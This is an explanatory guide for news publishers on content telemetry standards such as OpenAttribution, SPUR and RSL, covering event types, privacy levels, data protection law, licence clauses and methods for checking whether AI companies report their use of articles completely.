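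Marketplaces have the same problem on a larger scale because they serve articles from their own addresses. OpenAttribution's *Marketplaces and networks* therefore asks them for the article's permanent identifier as well.

The identifier for the fetch is also optional, and without it the service has to go back to matching reports by address and time. Publishers can press AI companies to include it by refusing requests without it, and OpenAttribution's Cloudflare guide has a rule for this. The rule is unsuitable to copy as written because it blocks only bots that Cloudflare has verified. It would let disguised scrapers through but block ordinary search crawlers, which have no reason to send the identifier.

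### Failures and how they show

Double counting is hard to see in a total. A sample summary in the API reference lists 9,100 events from the delivery network and 5,620 from AI agents, and gives the total as 14,720, the sum of the two. OpenAttribution says that its server merges matching reports, but the summary doesn't show how many it merged. If every agent report described a fetch that the network had also reported, the true number of fetches would be 9,100 and the total 62% too high. A publisher should ask whether a total counts reports or fetches. A sudden rise in retrievals on the day an AI company starts reporting is a likely sign of double counting.

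Other faults are easier to diagnose. The causes below come mostly from OpenAttribution's *Troubleshooting* page.

| What the user sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The domain stays unverified | The manifest is behind a login page or a bot check, contains a typing error, or is on a host that won't serve folders whose names start with a dot |
| Error 401 | The key is missing, incomplete or revoked |
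| Error 403 | The key works, but not for this action or this domain |
| No events and no error | The program has no key and discards each failed report, or it sends events to the wrong address |
| Error 404 when looking up a click | The agent or the publisher hasn't agreed to share the session, or the code is over 90 days old |

An empty dashboard is hard to interpret because it may be correct. A small site might get only a handful of AI visits a day, so OpenAttribution advises waiting days before worrying. Repeating the GPTBot test every week would be a better safeguard, since a missing test event means something is broken.

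A publisher can get the wrong address from OpenAttribution's own examples. According to its changelog, OpenAttribution moved event collection to a separate address in May, but its older sample manifests still give the previous one. A publisher that copied one of these samples could direct every cooperating AI company to an address from which, according to OpenAttribution, events never reach the dashboard. Bot checks are another easy mistake for newspapers, many of which now challenge or block unfamiliar bots. Unless they make an exception for the manifest, the AI company can't read where to send its reports.

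### How much to report, where and when

OpenAttribution's May documents define three conformance levels by how many of the event types an emitter reports. An emitter at the retrieval level reports only fetches. At the grounding level it also reports what it loaded into the context, and at the attribution level it reports the whole session, including citations, clicks and any purchase. In the interest-rate example, the Courier would receive three events from the agent at the retrieval level, five at grounding and seven at attribution.

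The retrieval level takes little work, and OpenAttribution's *Affiliate and ad networks* says it is the only part that works today without AI companies. When the publisher's own network does the reporting, this level adds little to a good server log except a common format. The grounding level probably provides the most useful information for the effort. The AI company can log the step in its own software without changing the app on the user's screen, and the Courier learns about the explainer in the cache. Only the attribution level exposes uncredited use, because it includes citations to compare with the grounded events. It also requires the company to record what users do, which takes more work and reveals more.

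The names of the levels need checking against version 1.0. SPUR's draft profile uses "grounding", as the May documents do, but OpenAttribution's shopping profile uses "citation", which isn't one of the three levels in its glossary.

A publisher must also decide who runs the endpoint. OpenAttribution's hosted service is free and saves the publisher from maintaining a server, but the publisher has to trust an outside organisation with commercially sensitive data. That organisation's database is also an attractive target for attackers because it can hold whole sessions covering many publishers' articles. OpenAttribution also provides its server software for free, so a publisher can run an endpoint itself and keep the data on its own network. The publisher then has to secure the server and keep up with changes to the format.

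Self-run endpoints also make more work for AI companies. The receiving server issues the session number, so if the ten articles came from eight publishers, each with its own server, the agent would have to open eight sessions for one question. It would also have to split the session before sending it, or each publisher would receive its rivals' events. SPUR's draft avoids this by letting the publisher choose the destination but routing an agent's events through a telemetry consumer. That seems the right compromise for most publishers, though it leaves the data with fewer organizations.

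An agent can send each event as it happens or upload the whole session afterwards in one request. Live reports let a newsroom see within minutes that assistants are using its coverage of a breaking story, and a crash loses only the last few events. But live reports need an endpoint that is always available and software that can resend a report without creating a duplicate. Events in the May format have their own identifiers, which makes duplicates easy to spot. A single upload is simpler and cheaper, and a company can use it to send old records again. It also gives the company time to edit the records before anyone else sees them. SPUR asks for live delivery in its draft profile, so an AI company should check its licence before it builds a system that relies on uploads.

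### The four privacy levels

Suppose the user typed, "Why did rates go up this morning, and what happens to my mortgage? I'm already two payments behind." The privacy level determines how much of that message the AI company shares.

| Privacy level | What the records could contain about the question |
|---|---|
| Full | The user's exact words and the complete answer |
| Summary | A description, such as "homeowner in arrears asks about a rate rise" |
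| Intent | A category, such as "personal finance" |
| Minimal | Nothing about the question, only which content was involved and token counts |

The minimal level is enough to count uses and base payments on them. It is less useful for Jon Slade's aim of learning where journalism helps people. The Courier would know that its explainer was popular, but not whether readers were interested in fixed rates or missed payments. The intent level would tell it a little more at modest risk. A summary can reveal nearly as much as the original, as the one in the table does, and writing it takes the company extra computing. The full level would help a publisher find answers that misquote it, but it gives a stranger's private conversation to another company.

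OpenAttribution describes its four levels as containing no personally identifiable information, but the full level can contain it, because people often type their names, illnesses and debts into chatbots. OpenAttribution concedes in its *Service privacy policy* (2026) that it cannot fully control what others put in free-form fields.

In OpenAttribution's scheme, the company that sends the events picks the disclosure level. SPUR's draft profile lets a licence set a "floor", a minimum level that the AI company may exceed. A licence that asks for the minimal level therefore doesn't stop the company from sending the user's exact words. To protect users, a licence also needs a maximum level, which is one of the first things to look for in version 1.0.

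### What a publisher could still work out

Leaving out the question doesn't make a record anonymous, because the event still has a session number, a time to the second and the address of an article. Even without a name, the addresses can reveal a lot about somebody's life if, for example, a session loads a local paper's articles on bankruptcy advice, a nearby divorce lawyer and one particular school.

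A click can let a publisher identify the user. Suppose the user is logged in to the Courier as a subscriber and clicks its link at 9:16:40. The Courier now has an engaged event for the article at that moment and its own record of who opened the page. Several readers might match if the article is this morning's lead story, but for last month's explainer there may be only one. The session number then connects that subscriber with every other Courier article the assistant used in the conversation, including articles the user never saw. If a publisher could also see an agent's links to earlier sessions, it might be able to connect the subscriber with articles used weeks earlier.

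A publisher could do all of this without breaking into anything. Telemetry services could make it harder by rounding the times they show publishers and leaving out links between sessions. They could also give each publisher a different number for the same session, so that two newspapers couldn't combine their records.

The reports from delivery networks carry a smaller risk. Springer's launch post promised that they contain only the bot's identity and the address it visited, but the sample event for Cloudflare also includes the visitor's country, its network and a technical fingerprint of its connection. These details are harmless when the visitor is a bot in a data centre. But some AI agents run in the user's own browser, and Cloudflare sometimes mistakes a person for a bot. In either case, the details describe a person's connection. The full address can also identify a reader, because newsletter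 links often end in a code that identifies the subscriber. Removing everything after the question mark in the address would protect that reader and fix many of the mismatched addresses.

Rival publishers are better protected from one another, at least by default, because each can read data only about its own domains. The main exception is the click lookup, which lets a retailer or advertising network see which articles lay behind a click. Its reply can list every article the agent retrieved in the session, from any publisher. The lookup is off unless both the agent and the publisher of the cited articles have switched it on. However, in the API reference's example, the reply includes a page from a third website that the agent retrieved but never cited, and the rule as written there doesn't require that site's consent. Data could also leak through an analytics firm that works for several newspapers,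 since the firm could use the session numbers to see which client's article an assistant preferred.

*Privacy-Preserving Attribution* (2025), a draft web standard for online advertising from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), would have browsers help produce only combined statistics about which advertisements lead to sales. Reports under SPUR's draft would instead describe individual events, with good reason, because nobody can check a total without seeing some of the records behind it. But every publisher doesn't need to hold every record for totals to be checked. Daily counts for each article would be enough for most invoices, and an auditor could inspect a sample of the individual events.

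### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK keeps in a similar form, applies to information about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A record without a name is still covered if its holder could reasonably work out whose it is. A publisher with subscriber accounts and click times could do this for at least some users, so it is safer to treat session records as personal data.

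Whoever decides why and how to use such data then needs a legal basis and must tell people about the use, collect no more than the purpose requires, and keep the data no longer than necessary. The AI company needs a legal basis for sending the events as well as for answering the question. A publisher that matches events with its subscriber list is making a new use of the data and must justify it separately.

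OpenAttribution relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't need the user's consent but requires weighing the organisation's interest against the user's. The case is reasonable for the minimal level, since publishers have an interest in knowing how others use their work and the intrusion can be small. It is much weaker for the full level, because information about health, religion or political opinions needs a further justification, often explicit consent, and an AI company can't know in advance which conversations will contain it.

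OpenAttribution keeps individual events for 24 months and daily totals indefinitely. Keeping events for two years may be reasonable if a licence lets the publisher dispute old invoices, but it is hard to see why a newspaper with no licence would need to know for that long what one person's assistant loaded at a particular second.

Users also have rights to see their data, to have it deleted and to object to its use. These rights are hard to exercise here because the telemetry service doesn't know who the users are, and they have probably never heard of it. Only the AI company is likely to know which session belongs to which account. For these rights to work, it has to tell its users about the reporting, keep the session numbers, and pass deletion requests on to everyone who received the events.

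## How a licence can require the reports

An AI company that ignores the standard breaks no rule, because the standard only describes how to report. A licence can turn reporting into an obligation. If a company wants permission to use articles from the Courier, the invented newspaper in the earlier examples, the Courier can make reports a condition of that permission. (This reaches only companies that want a licence. One that scrapes without permission has agreed to nothing.)

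The manifest can't require reports, because a publisher puts it on its own website and nobody else has to agree to it. OpenAttribution removed the conformance level from publishers' manifests in May, so a publisher can no longer use the file to state how much reporting it would like. According to Abu-Fadel, the specification works with or without licensing protocols. A publisher can therefore put the requirement in a signed contract, a licence file that software reads, or both.

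### The SPUR profile and its one tier

SPUR published a draft profile in June so that publishers wouldn't each have to write their own technical terms. A licence can refer to the profile by its web address. In the preview that the SPUR Coalition put online, the profile has one accreditation tier, "Compliant", with four requirements:

1. The company is a conforming emitter at any level, meaning that it reports in the standard's format and covers at least retrievals.
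2. It sends a separate record for each event, so daily totals alone are not enough.
3. It sends the records in real time.
4. It sends them to a destination that the publisher chooses.

The words "at any level" greatly weaken the tier. For the question about interest rates, an AI company could report its three retrievals of Courier articles, leave out the two articles it loaded into the context, and still be Compliant. The Courier's own log already shows two of those three retrievals. A publisher learns very little from hearing that a company is SPUR Compliant unless it also finds out which level the company reports.

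There is a reasonable case for a low bar. A higher one would exclude delivery networks and marketplaces, which can't see what happens to content after it is fetched, and an AI company may find it easier to start by reporting one event than five. But SPUR could have kept the low bar and still stated in the label which level was met.

This wording dates from June. SPUR keeps the profile in a separate GitHub project from the standard, so the release of version 1.0 doesn't settle whether "any level" still applies. Abu-Fadel and Sweeting both wrote about the October release, but neither discusses the tier. A publisher should read the current profile before relying on this wording. Naming a level in the licence avoids the uncertainty, whichever wording is in force.

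A publisher also shouldn't assume that anyone has inspected a company that calls itself Compliant. Langer reports that SPUR takes no position on how the standard will be enforced and expects other firms to offer auditing.

### What goes in which document

SPUR divides the terms among three documents.

| Document | Applies to | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | One licence | The demand: minimum conformance level, privacy floor, timing of delivery |
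| Manifest | One domain | The transport: signing keys, the domains the owner claims, the endpoint |
| Profile | Every licence that refers to it | What conforming means and how to assess it |

This lets a publisher change the manifest or a licence without changing the other. The Courier edits only the manifest when it replaces its signing keys, and only the relevant licence when it negotiates a stricter deal with one AI company.

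### The sample licence, line by line

SPUR's sample uses Really Simple Licensing (RSL), an open format for licences that software can read. A publisher writes a file stating which uses it permits, what it charges and what else it requires. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) defines a "reporting" element for conditions of this kind. With the Courier's details filled in and the addresses shortened, the sample looks like this:

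```xml
<reporting type="telemetry"
           profile="contenttelemetry.org/profiles/spur"
           endpoint="telemetry.example/events">
  <![CDATA[
  {
    "conformance_level": "grounding",
    "privacy_level": "minimal",
    "manifest": "courier.example/.well-known/content-telemetry.json"
  }
  ]]>
</reporting>
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| type | The Courier wants a report of each event. RSL's other types are "provenance", for where content came from, and "audit", for periodic or combined figures. |
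| profile | SPUR's rules apply. Software treats the address as a label and doesn't need to open it. A real licence needs the full address, including "https". |
| endpoint | Events must reach this destination. An agent's events can pass through a telemetry consumer on the way. |
| CDATA | The software reading the file should treat everything up to the closing brackets as plain text, so that punctuation in the settings can't break the file. |
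| conformance_level | The company must report at least what it retrieved and what it loaded into the context. |
| privacy_level | The company must disclose at least the minimal level, which contains nothing about the user's question. It may disclose more. |
| manifest | This is where to find the Courier's keys and domains. The line helps when the articles are on a different site from the licence. |

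The endpoint appears in both the licence and the manifest, and SPUR treats the manifest as the authority on where events go. A publisher should keep the two endpoints identical, because otherwise a company could send its reports to the wrong one and argue that it had complied.

SPUR's *Content Telemetry licence-binding reporting configuration*, a schema that lets software check the settings, makes only the conformance level compulsory. It also has two optional settings. One names the kind of permanent identifier the publisher uses for its content, such as a DOI, and the other sets delivery to "real_time" or "batch". A licence can therefore allow batch delivery, although the Compliant tier requires real-time delivery. It is unclear whether a company that uploads in batches under such a licence would still be Compliant.

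The schema also accepts settings it doesn't define. If the Courier misspelled "privacy_level", the file would pass the check without the privacy requirement. A wrong value is easier to catch. The schema allows only three levels, "retrieval", "grounding" and "citation", so it would reject "attribution", OpenAttribution's name for the top level.

### What happens when the licence goes live

Under RSL's rules, if a company's software doesn't recognise the profile or can't meet it, the company must treat the use as unlicensed. This makes reporting a condition of the licence, but it also means that a publisher that adds this element today is telling every AI company that follows RSL's rules but can't yet send SPUR's events to stop using its articles.

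Some publishers would be happy with that. A publisher that wants to keep its AI traffic while companies build the software could write a start date into its contracts and add the element to its public licence later. RSL allows several licences for the same page, so the Courier could also try offering a cheaper licence that requires reports and a more expensive one that doesn't. This is risky, because a company must satisfy every reporting requirement that applies to an activity, and the requirement in the cheaper licence might still apply to a company that chose the more expensive one.

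Copying the example in the RSL specification could be an expensive mistake. The example uses SPUR's profile and permits "ai-input", RSL's term for putting content into a model to produce an answer, but it has no payment element. Under RSL's rules, a licence without one is free, so the Courier would be giving away the use of its journalism in return for reports. That might be a sensible trade for a few months, to learn what the articles are worth, if the publisher makes it deliberately.

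A publisher needs to choose the permitted uses just as carefully. RSL has a separate term, "ai-index", for keeping content in an AI system's index or retrieval database, so a licence that permits only "ai-input" arguably doesn't let the company keep the copy of the mortgage explainer that its assistant loaded from the cache. The broadest term, "ai-all", includes training, which produces none of the five events, so a publisher that permitted "ai-all" would get no telemetry reports on training.

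Changes can also take time to reach companies, because a company may rely for 30 days on the version it has already read, unless the licence sets a shorter period. The address of SPUR's profile contains no version number, so if SPUR revises the text there, a licence that links to it could come to mean something neither side agreed to. A signed contract should give the profile's version and date, and preferably attach a copy.

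### The tools around it

Telemetry begins when an AI company fetches an article. Publishers have other tools for deciding who may fetch it and on what terms.

The oldest is robots.txt, which can't require payment or reports and is often ignored by bots. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the robots.txt standard, has been working on AI Preferences, a shared vocabulary that would let a site, for example, accept search but refuse training. The RSL Technical Steering Committee may add that vocabulary to RSL once it is available, and for now includes the terms of Content Signals, a similar scheme from Cloudflare. A preference in standard words would leave less room for misunderstanding, but the publisher would still need a licence to get reports.

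RSL adds a "License" line to robots.txt that points to the licence file. The line can apply to every bot or only to named ones, so the Courier could give one company's crawler different terms from the rest. The specification has been a finished recommendation since December 2025, but it has evidently changed since then, because it cites a SPUR profile that appeared six months later.

Few newspapers have added the line. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for the news industry, checked 502 publishers' robots.txt files and found it in two, those of Bild and the Guardian, according to IPTC's *RSL — License*. The count misses licences that publishers attach elsewhere, such as in a page's code or a news feed. Far more publishers have joined RSL's licensing body, which is now taking the name Internet Licensing Collective. *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*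 (久遠, 2026) puts the number at more than 3,000 media brands and publishers, all under a single blanket licence.

Yahoo became the collective's first licensee in November, for its AI search engine Scout. It pays one fee for the whole collection, and publishers receive money according to how Scout uses their content (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). These payments depend on counting uses, so a licence like this is a natural place to require SPUR's events. It could also get reports for small publishers that couldn't negotiate them alone.

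The Content Monetization Protocols (CoMP) come from the IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising. In July, Digiday described CoMP as focused on the stage before a crawl, including bot management and ways to charge for access. CoMP overlaps much more with RSL than with SPUR's standard, so a publisher could use CoMP to agree terms of access and SPUR's events to learn what happened to its content afterwards.

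Charging per crawl is simpler still. When a bot requests a page, the publisher's server can reply with 402, the web's standard code for "Payment Required", and a link to the licence, then withhold the page until the bot's owner pays. The publisher needs no reports for this because it can count the fetches itself, but the charge doesn't depend on how often answers later use the article. TollBit and two other start-ups, Redpine and MonetizationOS, have told SPUR that they plan to build the five events into their products.

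To apply a licence, the Courier also needs to know which visitors are licensees, and it can't rely on the name a bot gives. RSL addresses this with a licence server. Under the draft Open License Protocol, the server's operator issues each company an identifier and a secret, much like a username and password. RSL's *license servers* explains that the server can then confirm that a crawler holds a free or paid licence. A publisher can require this registration even when it charges nothing, and would then have a list of the companies that owe it reports.

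OpenAttribution has its own draft format for verifiable agent identity, AIMS, which it merged into its telemetry specification in May. Either approach identifies only companies that choose to identify themselves. A scraper disguised as an ordinary browser won't register, so the publisher still has to detect and block it.

### Clauses to put in a licence

A signed contract can settle points that the sample file has no field for. A publisher should cover at least these:

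1. The products and companies that must report, including apps that other businesses build on the licensee's model, and which company sends each event.
2. The permitted uses, with separate terms for live answers, stored copies and training.
3. The version and date of the standard and the profile, and how the parties will agree to adopt a later one.
4. The events the company must report, by name. "Grounding" is a sensible minimum level.
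5. Rules for doubtful cases: cached copies, search snippets, summaries made by another model, and articles that stay in the context for several questions.
6. Articles that the company gets from scraping services or syndication partners, which it should report as if it had fetched them from the publisher.
7. The destination, the time limit for delivery, and a duty to resend anything lost in a failure.
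8. A maximum as well as a minimum privacy level, a date for deleting records, and a ban on using them to identify readers.
9. The right to audit the company's records, which Buttle recommends negotiating into every deal.
10. What happens if the reports stop: how long the company has to fix the fault, what it pays in the meantime, and when its permission ends.

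## How to check that the reports are true and complete

If a licence charges by use, the AI company that counts the uses also pays the bill. Book publishers are in a similar position when they report sales to authors, which is why authors' contracts often allow an audit. Langer reports that, by the account of SPUR's own June draft, four of the five events have no independent observer. A publisher can use its servers to confirm retrievals, but it relies on the AI company for data about everything that happens afterwards.

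Missing reports should worry a publisher more than false ones. Each reported event adds to a company's bill, so the company has little reason to invent events. A missing report is also harder to notice, because the publisher has no record to check.

### What a publisher can confirm alone

The draft's wording is slightly too pessimistic. A publisher can see some of the last four events for itself, though it can't observe them in full.

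| Event | What the Courier can confirm alone | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | Fetches from its own site | Use of a cached copy, or of a copy from a scraping service |
| Grounded | Very little, unless an answer repeats something that only the Courier published | Which articles the assistant loaded |
| Cited | Citations in answers to its own staff's questions | Citations in everyone else's answers |
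| Presented | What appears on its own staff's screens | What other users saw |
| Engaged | Clicks that arrive at its site | Copying, expanding, or telling an agent to act |

Clicks are the easiest of the later events to check. If the assistant adds a click token to the link, the assistant and the destination site can each report the click with that token, and OpenAttribution treats the two reports as confirming each other.

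But arriving clicks are a poor guide to anything else. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *IAB blueprint highlights gaps in measuring AI's sales impact* that people who had been recommended a brand by an AI assistant were 2.5 times more likely to visit its website within a week, but only 8.8% of those visits were attributed to AI referrals. News readers may behave differently, but someone who reads an answer and types in the Courier's address the next day leaves no click for either side to report.

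Grounding without citation is the biggest gap in these checks. For the cached mortgage explainer, the Courier had no log entry, link or click to compare with the report.

OpenAttribution's *Measuring content influence in AI assistants* (2026) refers to an analysis by the search-data company Ahrefs, in which ChatGPT cited half of the 23.4 million web addresses it had retrieved. Reddit accounted for about two thirds of the uncited ones. Without Reddit, the cited share rises to roughly three quarters, so a newspaper shouldn't treat one half as normal for its own articles. The figures don't show how many of the uncited pages reached the model's context, which is what a publisher most needs to know.

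### What a signature proves

The sender digitally signs each report with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the report came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has changed it since.

This protects the Courier against forged reports and against a telemetry service that alters reports on the way, but it doesn't ensure that the reports are true or complete. A company can validly sign a record saying that it loaded 200 tokens when it loaded 2,100. If only 70 of 100 events are reported, the 70 valid signatures won't reveal that 30 are missing. According to Langer, the June draft conceded both points.

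Numbering the events before signing them would help a little. If the Courier received numbers 1 to 50 and 52 to 70, it would know number 51 was missing. But events the company never logged would have no numbers, so a company that didn't log cached articles would still produce an unbroken sequence.

Signatures are still worth requiring because they help in a dispute. The company can't deny having sent a report it signed, and it can't show an auditor a different version without contradicting the signed one.

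### Matching the logs

The cheapest check is to compare the publisher's own record of fetches with the retrieved events that the AI company sends. If both sides use the shared identifier for each fetch, the telemetry service can do this automatically. Each fetch then falls into one of three groups:

- It appears in both records, which confirms it.
- It appears only in the publisher's log. Either the company failed to report it or someone else used its bot's name. The publisher can check the visitor's network address against the ranges that companies such as OpenAI publish for their bots.
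- It appears only in the company's report. The assistant may have used a cached copy or bought the text from a scraping service, or the publisher's delivery network may have served the page without the server's involvement.

Suppose the Courier's log shows 10,000 verified fetches by one company in a week. If the company reports 9,900 of them, a few lost messages would explain the gap. If it reports 6,000, the Courier should ask why. This check covers every direct fetch, so the result doesn't depend on which fetches happen to be sampled.

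Corrections to an article can also help show how old a cached copy is and where it came from. Suppose the Courier corrected a figure in its explainer on 12 October, and an answer on 20 October contains the corrected figure. If the answer drew on the explainer, the copy must date from after the correction. If the log shows no fetch by the AI company since then, the text probably came through a supplier.

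However, this comparison doesn't cover anything after the fetch. Accurate retrieved events are weak evidence that a company's grounded events are accurate, because the company knows the publisher can check only the retrieved ones.

### Test questions

Citations leave visible evidence, so a publisher can ask an assistant questions, record which answers cite it, and look for the matching events.

Suppose Courier staff ask the assistant 600 questions over two weeks and save each answer with its links and the exact time. In 120 of the answers, the assistant visibly cites the Courier. The Courier then searches the reports for those 120 citations and finds 90, so the company reported 75% of them.

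With only 120 answers, that figure could be too high or too low by chance. The standard error is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 120, or about 0.04. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 83%. To cut the margin to 3 points, the Courier would need about 800 answers that cite it.

The estimate can also show roughly how large the shortfall is. If the company reported 30,000 citations for the month, the true number would be about 40,000, and probably between 36,000 and 45,000. A company is unlikely to accept an invoice calculated this way unless its contract requires it to, but the estimate is a good reason to demand an explanation.

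The interval accounts only for chance error, so the test answers must also resemble ordinary ones. Asking 12 questions ten times each gives much less evidence than asking 120 different questions, because one fault could affect all ten repeats of a question. Staff should test the free and paid versions of the phone app, the website and any voice product, since each may use different software. They should use ordinary accounts away from the office network, so that the company can't easily recognise the test and report it with special care.

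The choice of questions matters even more if the Courier wants to know how often assistants cite it. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for online advertising, defines a citation rate as the share of responses that cite a brand. PPC Land's *Only 16% of brands track AI visibility as IAB sets measurement standard* reports the IAB's warning that a related measure, how often responses mention a brand, changes with the set of questions. The same must be true of citations, so a newspaper that asks mainly about its own scoops will overestimate how often assistants cite it.

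Staff need to save each answer when they first see it, because they may never get it again. OpenAttribution cites an experiment in which Rand Fishkin, of the marketing research firm SparkToro, tested repeated requests to ChatGPT and Google's AI for brand recommendations. The same question produced the same list of brands less than once in 100 runs.

The 30 missing citations may have an innocent explanation. If 26 of them came from the phone app, the app probably has a software fault. Others might be Associated Press stories whose events went to AP. The Courier should look for such patterns and ask the company about them before accusing it of dishonesty.

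A matched event confirms only that the answer named the Courier, not that the Courier's article supports the answer. In a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union that OpenAttribution cites, 31% of 2,709 responses from four assistants had significant sourcing problems, including claims that the cited source didn't support.

The 75% figure doesn't measure grounding without citation, because the Courier selected the 120 answers for their visible citations. A company could report all 120 and still leave out every article it used without citing.

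### Why totals are not enough

If the company sent only daily totals, the Courier couldn't run this test. Suppose the company reports 3,400 citations of the morning's interest-rate story, and the Courier's staff saw two of them. Seeing two is equally consistent with a true total of 3,000, 3,400 or 4,500.

With a separate record for each event, the Courier can look for a citation of the right article within, say, five seconds before or after each saved answer. This works badly for popular articles. An article with 3,400 citations a day is cited about every 25 seconds, so if the test event is missing, a citation from someone else's conversation will fall within the ten-second window about a third of the time. The Courier would wrongly count it as a match, and the 75% would be too high. For an article with 20 citations a day, the chance of a false match is about 0.2%. Staff should therefore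 ask about less popular articles, or ask about several in one conversation and look for a session that contains them all.

Matching also conflicts with protecting readers' privacy. If the telemetry service rounds times to the hour to make users harder to identify, the chance of a false match for the article with 20 citations a day rises above half. As a reasonable compromise, the service could keep the exact times and do the matching itself. The Courier would submit its list of test answers, and the service would report only which ones had a matching event.

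SPUR's draft profile also requires real-time delivery, which makes these tests harder to cheat on. A company that has to send its records within seconds can't wait to find out which answers a publisher has saved.

### Distinctive text

To detect copying, a newspaper can include true details that appear nowhere else, such as a figure from its own survey or a name it has coined for an index. Mapmakers used to draw fake streets for the same purpose, but a newspaper can't print false facts.

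Suppose the Courier calculates from its own data that a typical borrower will pay £1,437 more a year, and publishes the figure only in its mortgage explainer. If an assistant gives that figure without credit the next day, it almost certainly had the explainer or a copy of it in its context. The Courier can check the reports for a grounded event. This is the only check a publisher can run from outside that covers uncredited use.

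The Courier could repeat this with many articles. If 40 answers contained such details without credit and the Courier found grounded events for 22 of them, the reported share would be 55%, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 70%. This estimate would be imprecise but still strong evidence that the company was leaving out many grounded events.

The test can give evidence that an assistant loaded the explainer, but it can't rule that out. If the figure doesn't appear, the assistant may still have used other parts of the explainer or rounded the figure to "about £1,400". The evidence also gets weaker with time, because other newspapers may repeat the figure and a later model may learn it in training. The Courier therefore needs to test soon after publication and keep adding new details.

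The detail has to be in text that the assistant's software can read. *Make your site readable by AI agents*, from the hosting company Vercel, describes 190 controlled tests that Vercel and the research lab ora.ai ran to see whether two fetching programs could retrieve a planted answer. One program, which only fetched pages, missed the answer when the page needed JavaScript (code that a browser runs) to display it. Both programs missed it when the site refused the request. The tests measured access to pages, not reporting, but they show how easily a publisher could mistake a technical failure for a sign that nobody used the article.

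A publisher can also give different visitors slightly different wording. Suppose it sends "a typical borrower" to one scraping service and "an average borrower" to everyone else. If an AI answer quotes the sentence with "a typical borrower", that points to that service. All the versions have to be accurate, and the publisher should avoid hidden text, which a search engine or an AI company could reasonably treat as an attempt to manipulate it.

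### Audits inside the AI company

Buttle doesn't dispute that the events depend on trust. He told Langer that publishers should negotiate audit rights into their deals, and that intermediaries between publishers and AI companies should do the checking for them. He also expects the market to develop so that accurate data benefits both sides.

An audit can check what outside tests can't, if the auditor starts with the right records. An auditor who only checks the evidence for each reported event will find false reports but not missing ones. To find those, the auditor has to start with the company's record of what its software loaded into the context, work out which events it should have sent, and compare them with the events that arrived.

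Choosing conversations at random would waste most of the auditor's time. If the Courier's articles appear in one answer in 5,000, a random sample of 1,000 answers will most likely contain none. The auditor has to search the stored contexts for both the Courier's web address and passages of its text, since a copy from a scraping service may lack the address. A joint audit for many publishers would be more efficient because each stored conversation could contain articles from several of them.

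An audit also requires the company to have kept the contexts. If the company deletes them after 30 days, an annual audit can examine only the last month, and the company knows in advance which month that will be. Keeping every user's conversations for a year would help publishers check their invoices, but it would take too much privacy from users. It would be better to keep a small random sample for longer, chosen by a method the auditor controls. The auditor would see the conversations, and the publisher would see only the results.

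Records that the company keeps for other purposes are particularly useful. According to OpenAttribution, Anthropic's developer interface returns lists of retrieved pages, Gemini's links parts of an answer to the passages behind them, and Perplexity's returns citations. These come from the same companies that would send the telemetry, so they aren't independent. But a company that wanted to hide its use of an article would have to keep its products for developers consistent with its reports to publishers. (A tester should remember that the developer version may not behave like the consumer app.)

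A publisher without audit rights may have to sue to see a company's figures. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Ad tech's most reliable numbers this week had to be pried out* that litigation had made public data on clicks from Microsoft's Copilot. Few local newspapers could afford to sue, and few could negotiate an individual audit, so Buttle's answer works best for publishers that already have bargaining power.

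### Intermediaries and certificates

Smaller publishers can more realistically hope that a marketplace or an audit firm will check the reports for many of them at once. A marketplace can independently count how often an assistant fetches articles through it, but it can't confirm what the assistant loaded or cited any better than the publisher can.

To check grounding, an intermediary would need access to the AI company's systems. The intermediary might supply the software that assembles the context, or regularly inspect that software and its records. The AI company would have to agree to either, so having intermediaries doesn't by itself solve the problem.

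A certificate can confirm that a company follows a rule even if the rule is bad. OpenAttribution gives the example of Partnerize, an affiliate marketing company. Its certificate from the Alliance for Audited Media confirms that it follows its own stated method for estimating publishers' influence, not that the method is good. Similarly, an auditor could truthfully certify that an assistant follows a policy of never logging cached articles as grounded. Before relying on a certificate, a publisher should ask which definition of each event the auditor used, whether the auditor looked for missing events, and which products the audit covered.

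### What advertising and scholarly publishing did

Buttle's main precedent is online advertising, where fraud was once rampant but became a much smaller problem as verification became part of the market's infrastructure. He told Langer that licensing is going through the same process.

In the United States, the Media Rating Council (MRC) accredits companies that measure advertising, and auditors check them against its standards. Rijo (2026), in *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*, describes how the MRC is extending this work to AI. The MRC already applies seven standards and nine AI principles in its audits. It plans to publish the first draft of its new AI standards for comment in early 2027 and a second batch by the middle of the year. In July it had expected to finish in early 2027, so the work is taking longer than even this established auditing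 body expected. The planned standards cover AI in advertising measurement and ads inside AI products, but the listed topics don't include the use of news articles in answers.

Advertising is easier to verify because an advertiser can have its ad load from a verification company's server, or attach that company's code to it, so an outsider records the display directly. Nothing comparable happens when an assistant copies the Courier's text into a context. The incentives also differ, because a website that sells ads gains by counting displays that never happened, while an AI company that pays by use would gain by leaving out real uses. An auditor can test a reported display by asking for the evidence behind it, but has to search the AI company's own systems to find an omitted use.

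Scholarly publishing has a precedent in COUNTER, a non-profit that sets the rules for counting how often people use online journals and books. Publishers report these counts to subscribing libraries, which consider them when deciding what to renew. Independent auditors check the reports by carrying out a known set of searches and downloads and comparing them with the figures the publisher's system produces. The Courier's test questions use the same idea. But under COUNTER too, the seller sends the report and benefits from a high count.

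COUNTER's experience also suggests that auditors need a firm definition before they can test anything. COUNTER's *Standards for Provenance, Attribution, and Usage in the AI Ecosystem* (2026) defines "meaningful use" by AI as content that a system specifically incorporates into its final answer, not content it merely retrieved or considered. This is narrower than counting every article loaded into the context, and considerably harder to audit, because the auditor would have to decide which of the loaded articles the model drew on. Loading is therefore the better event for SPUR to audit. COUNTER is also considering a wider measure that includes everything an AI system assesses.

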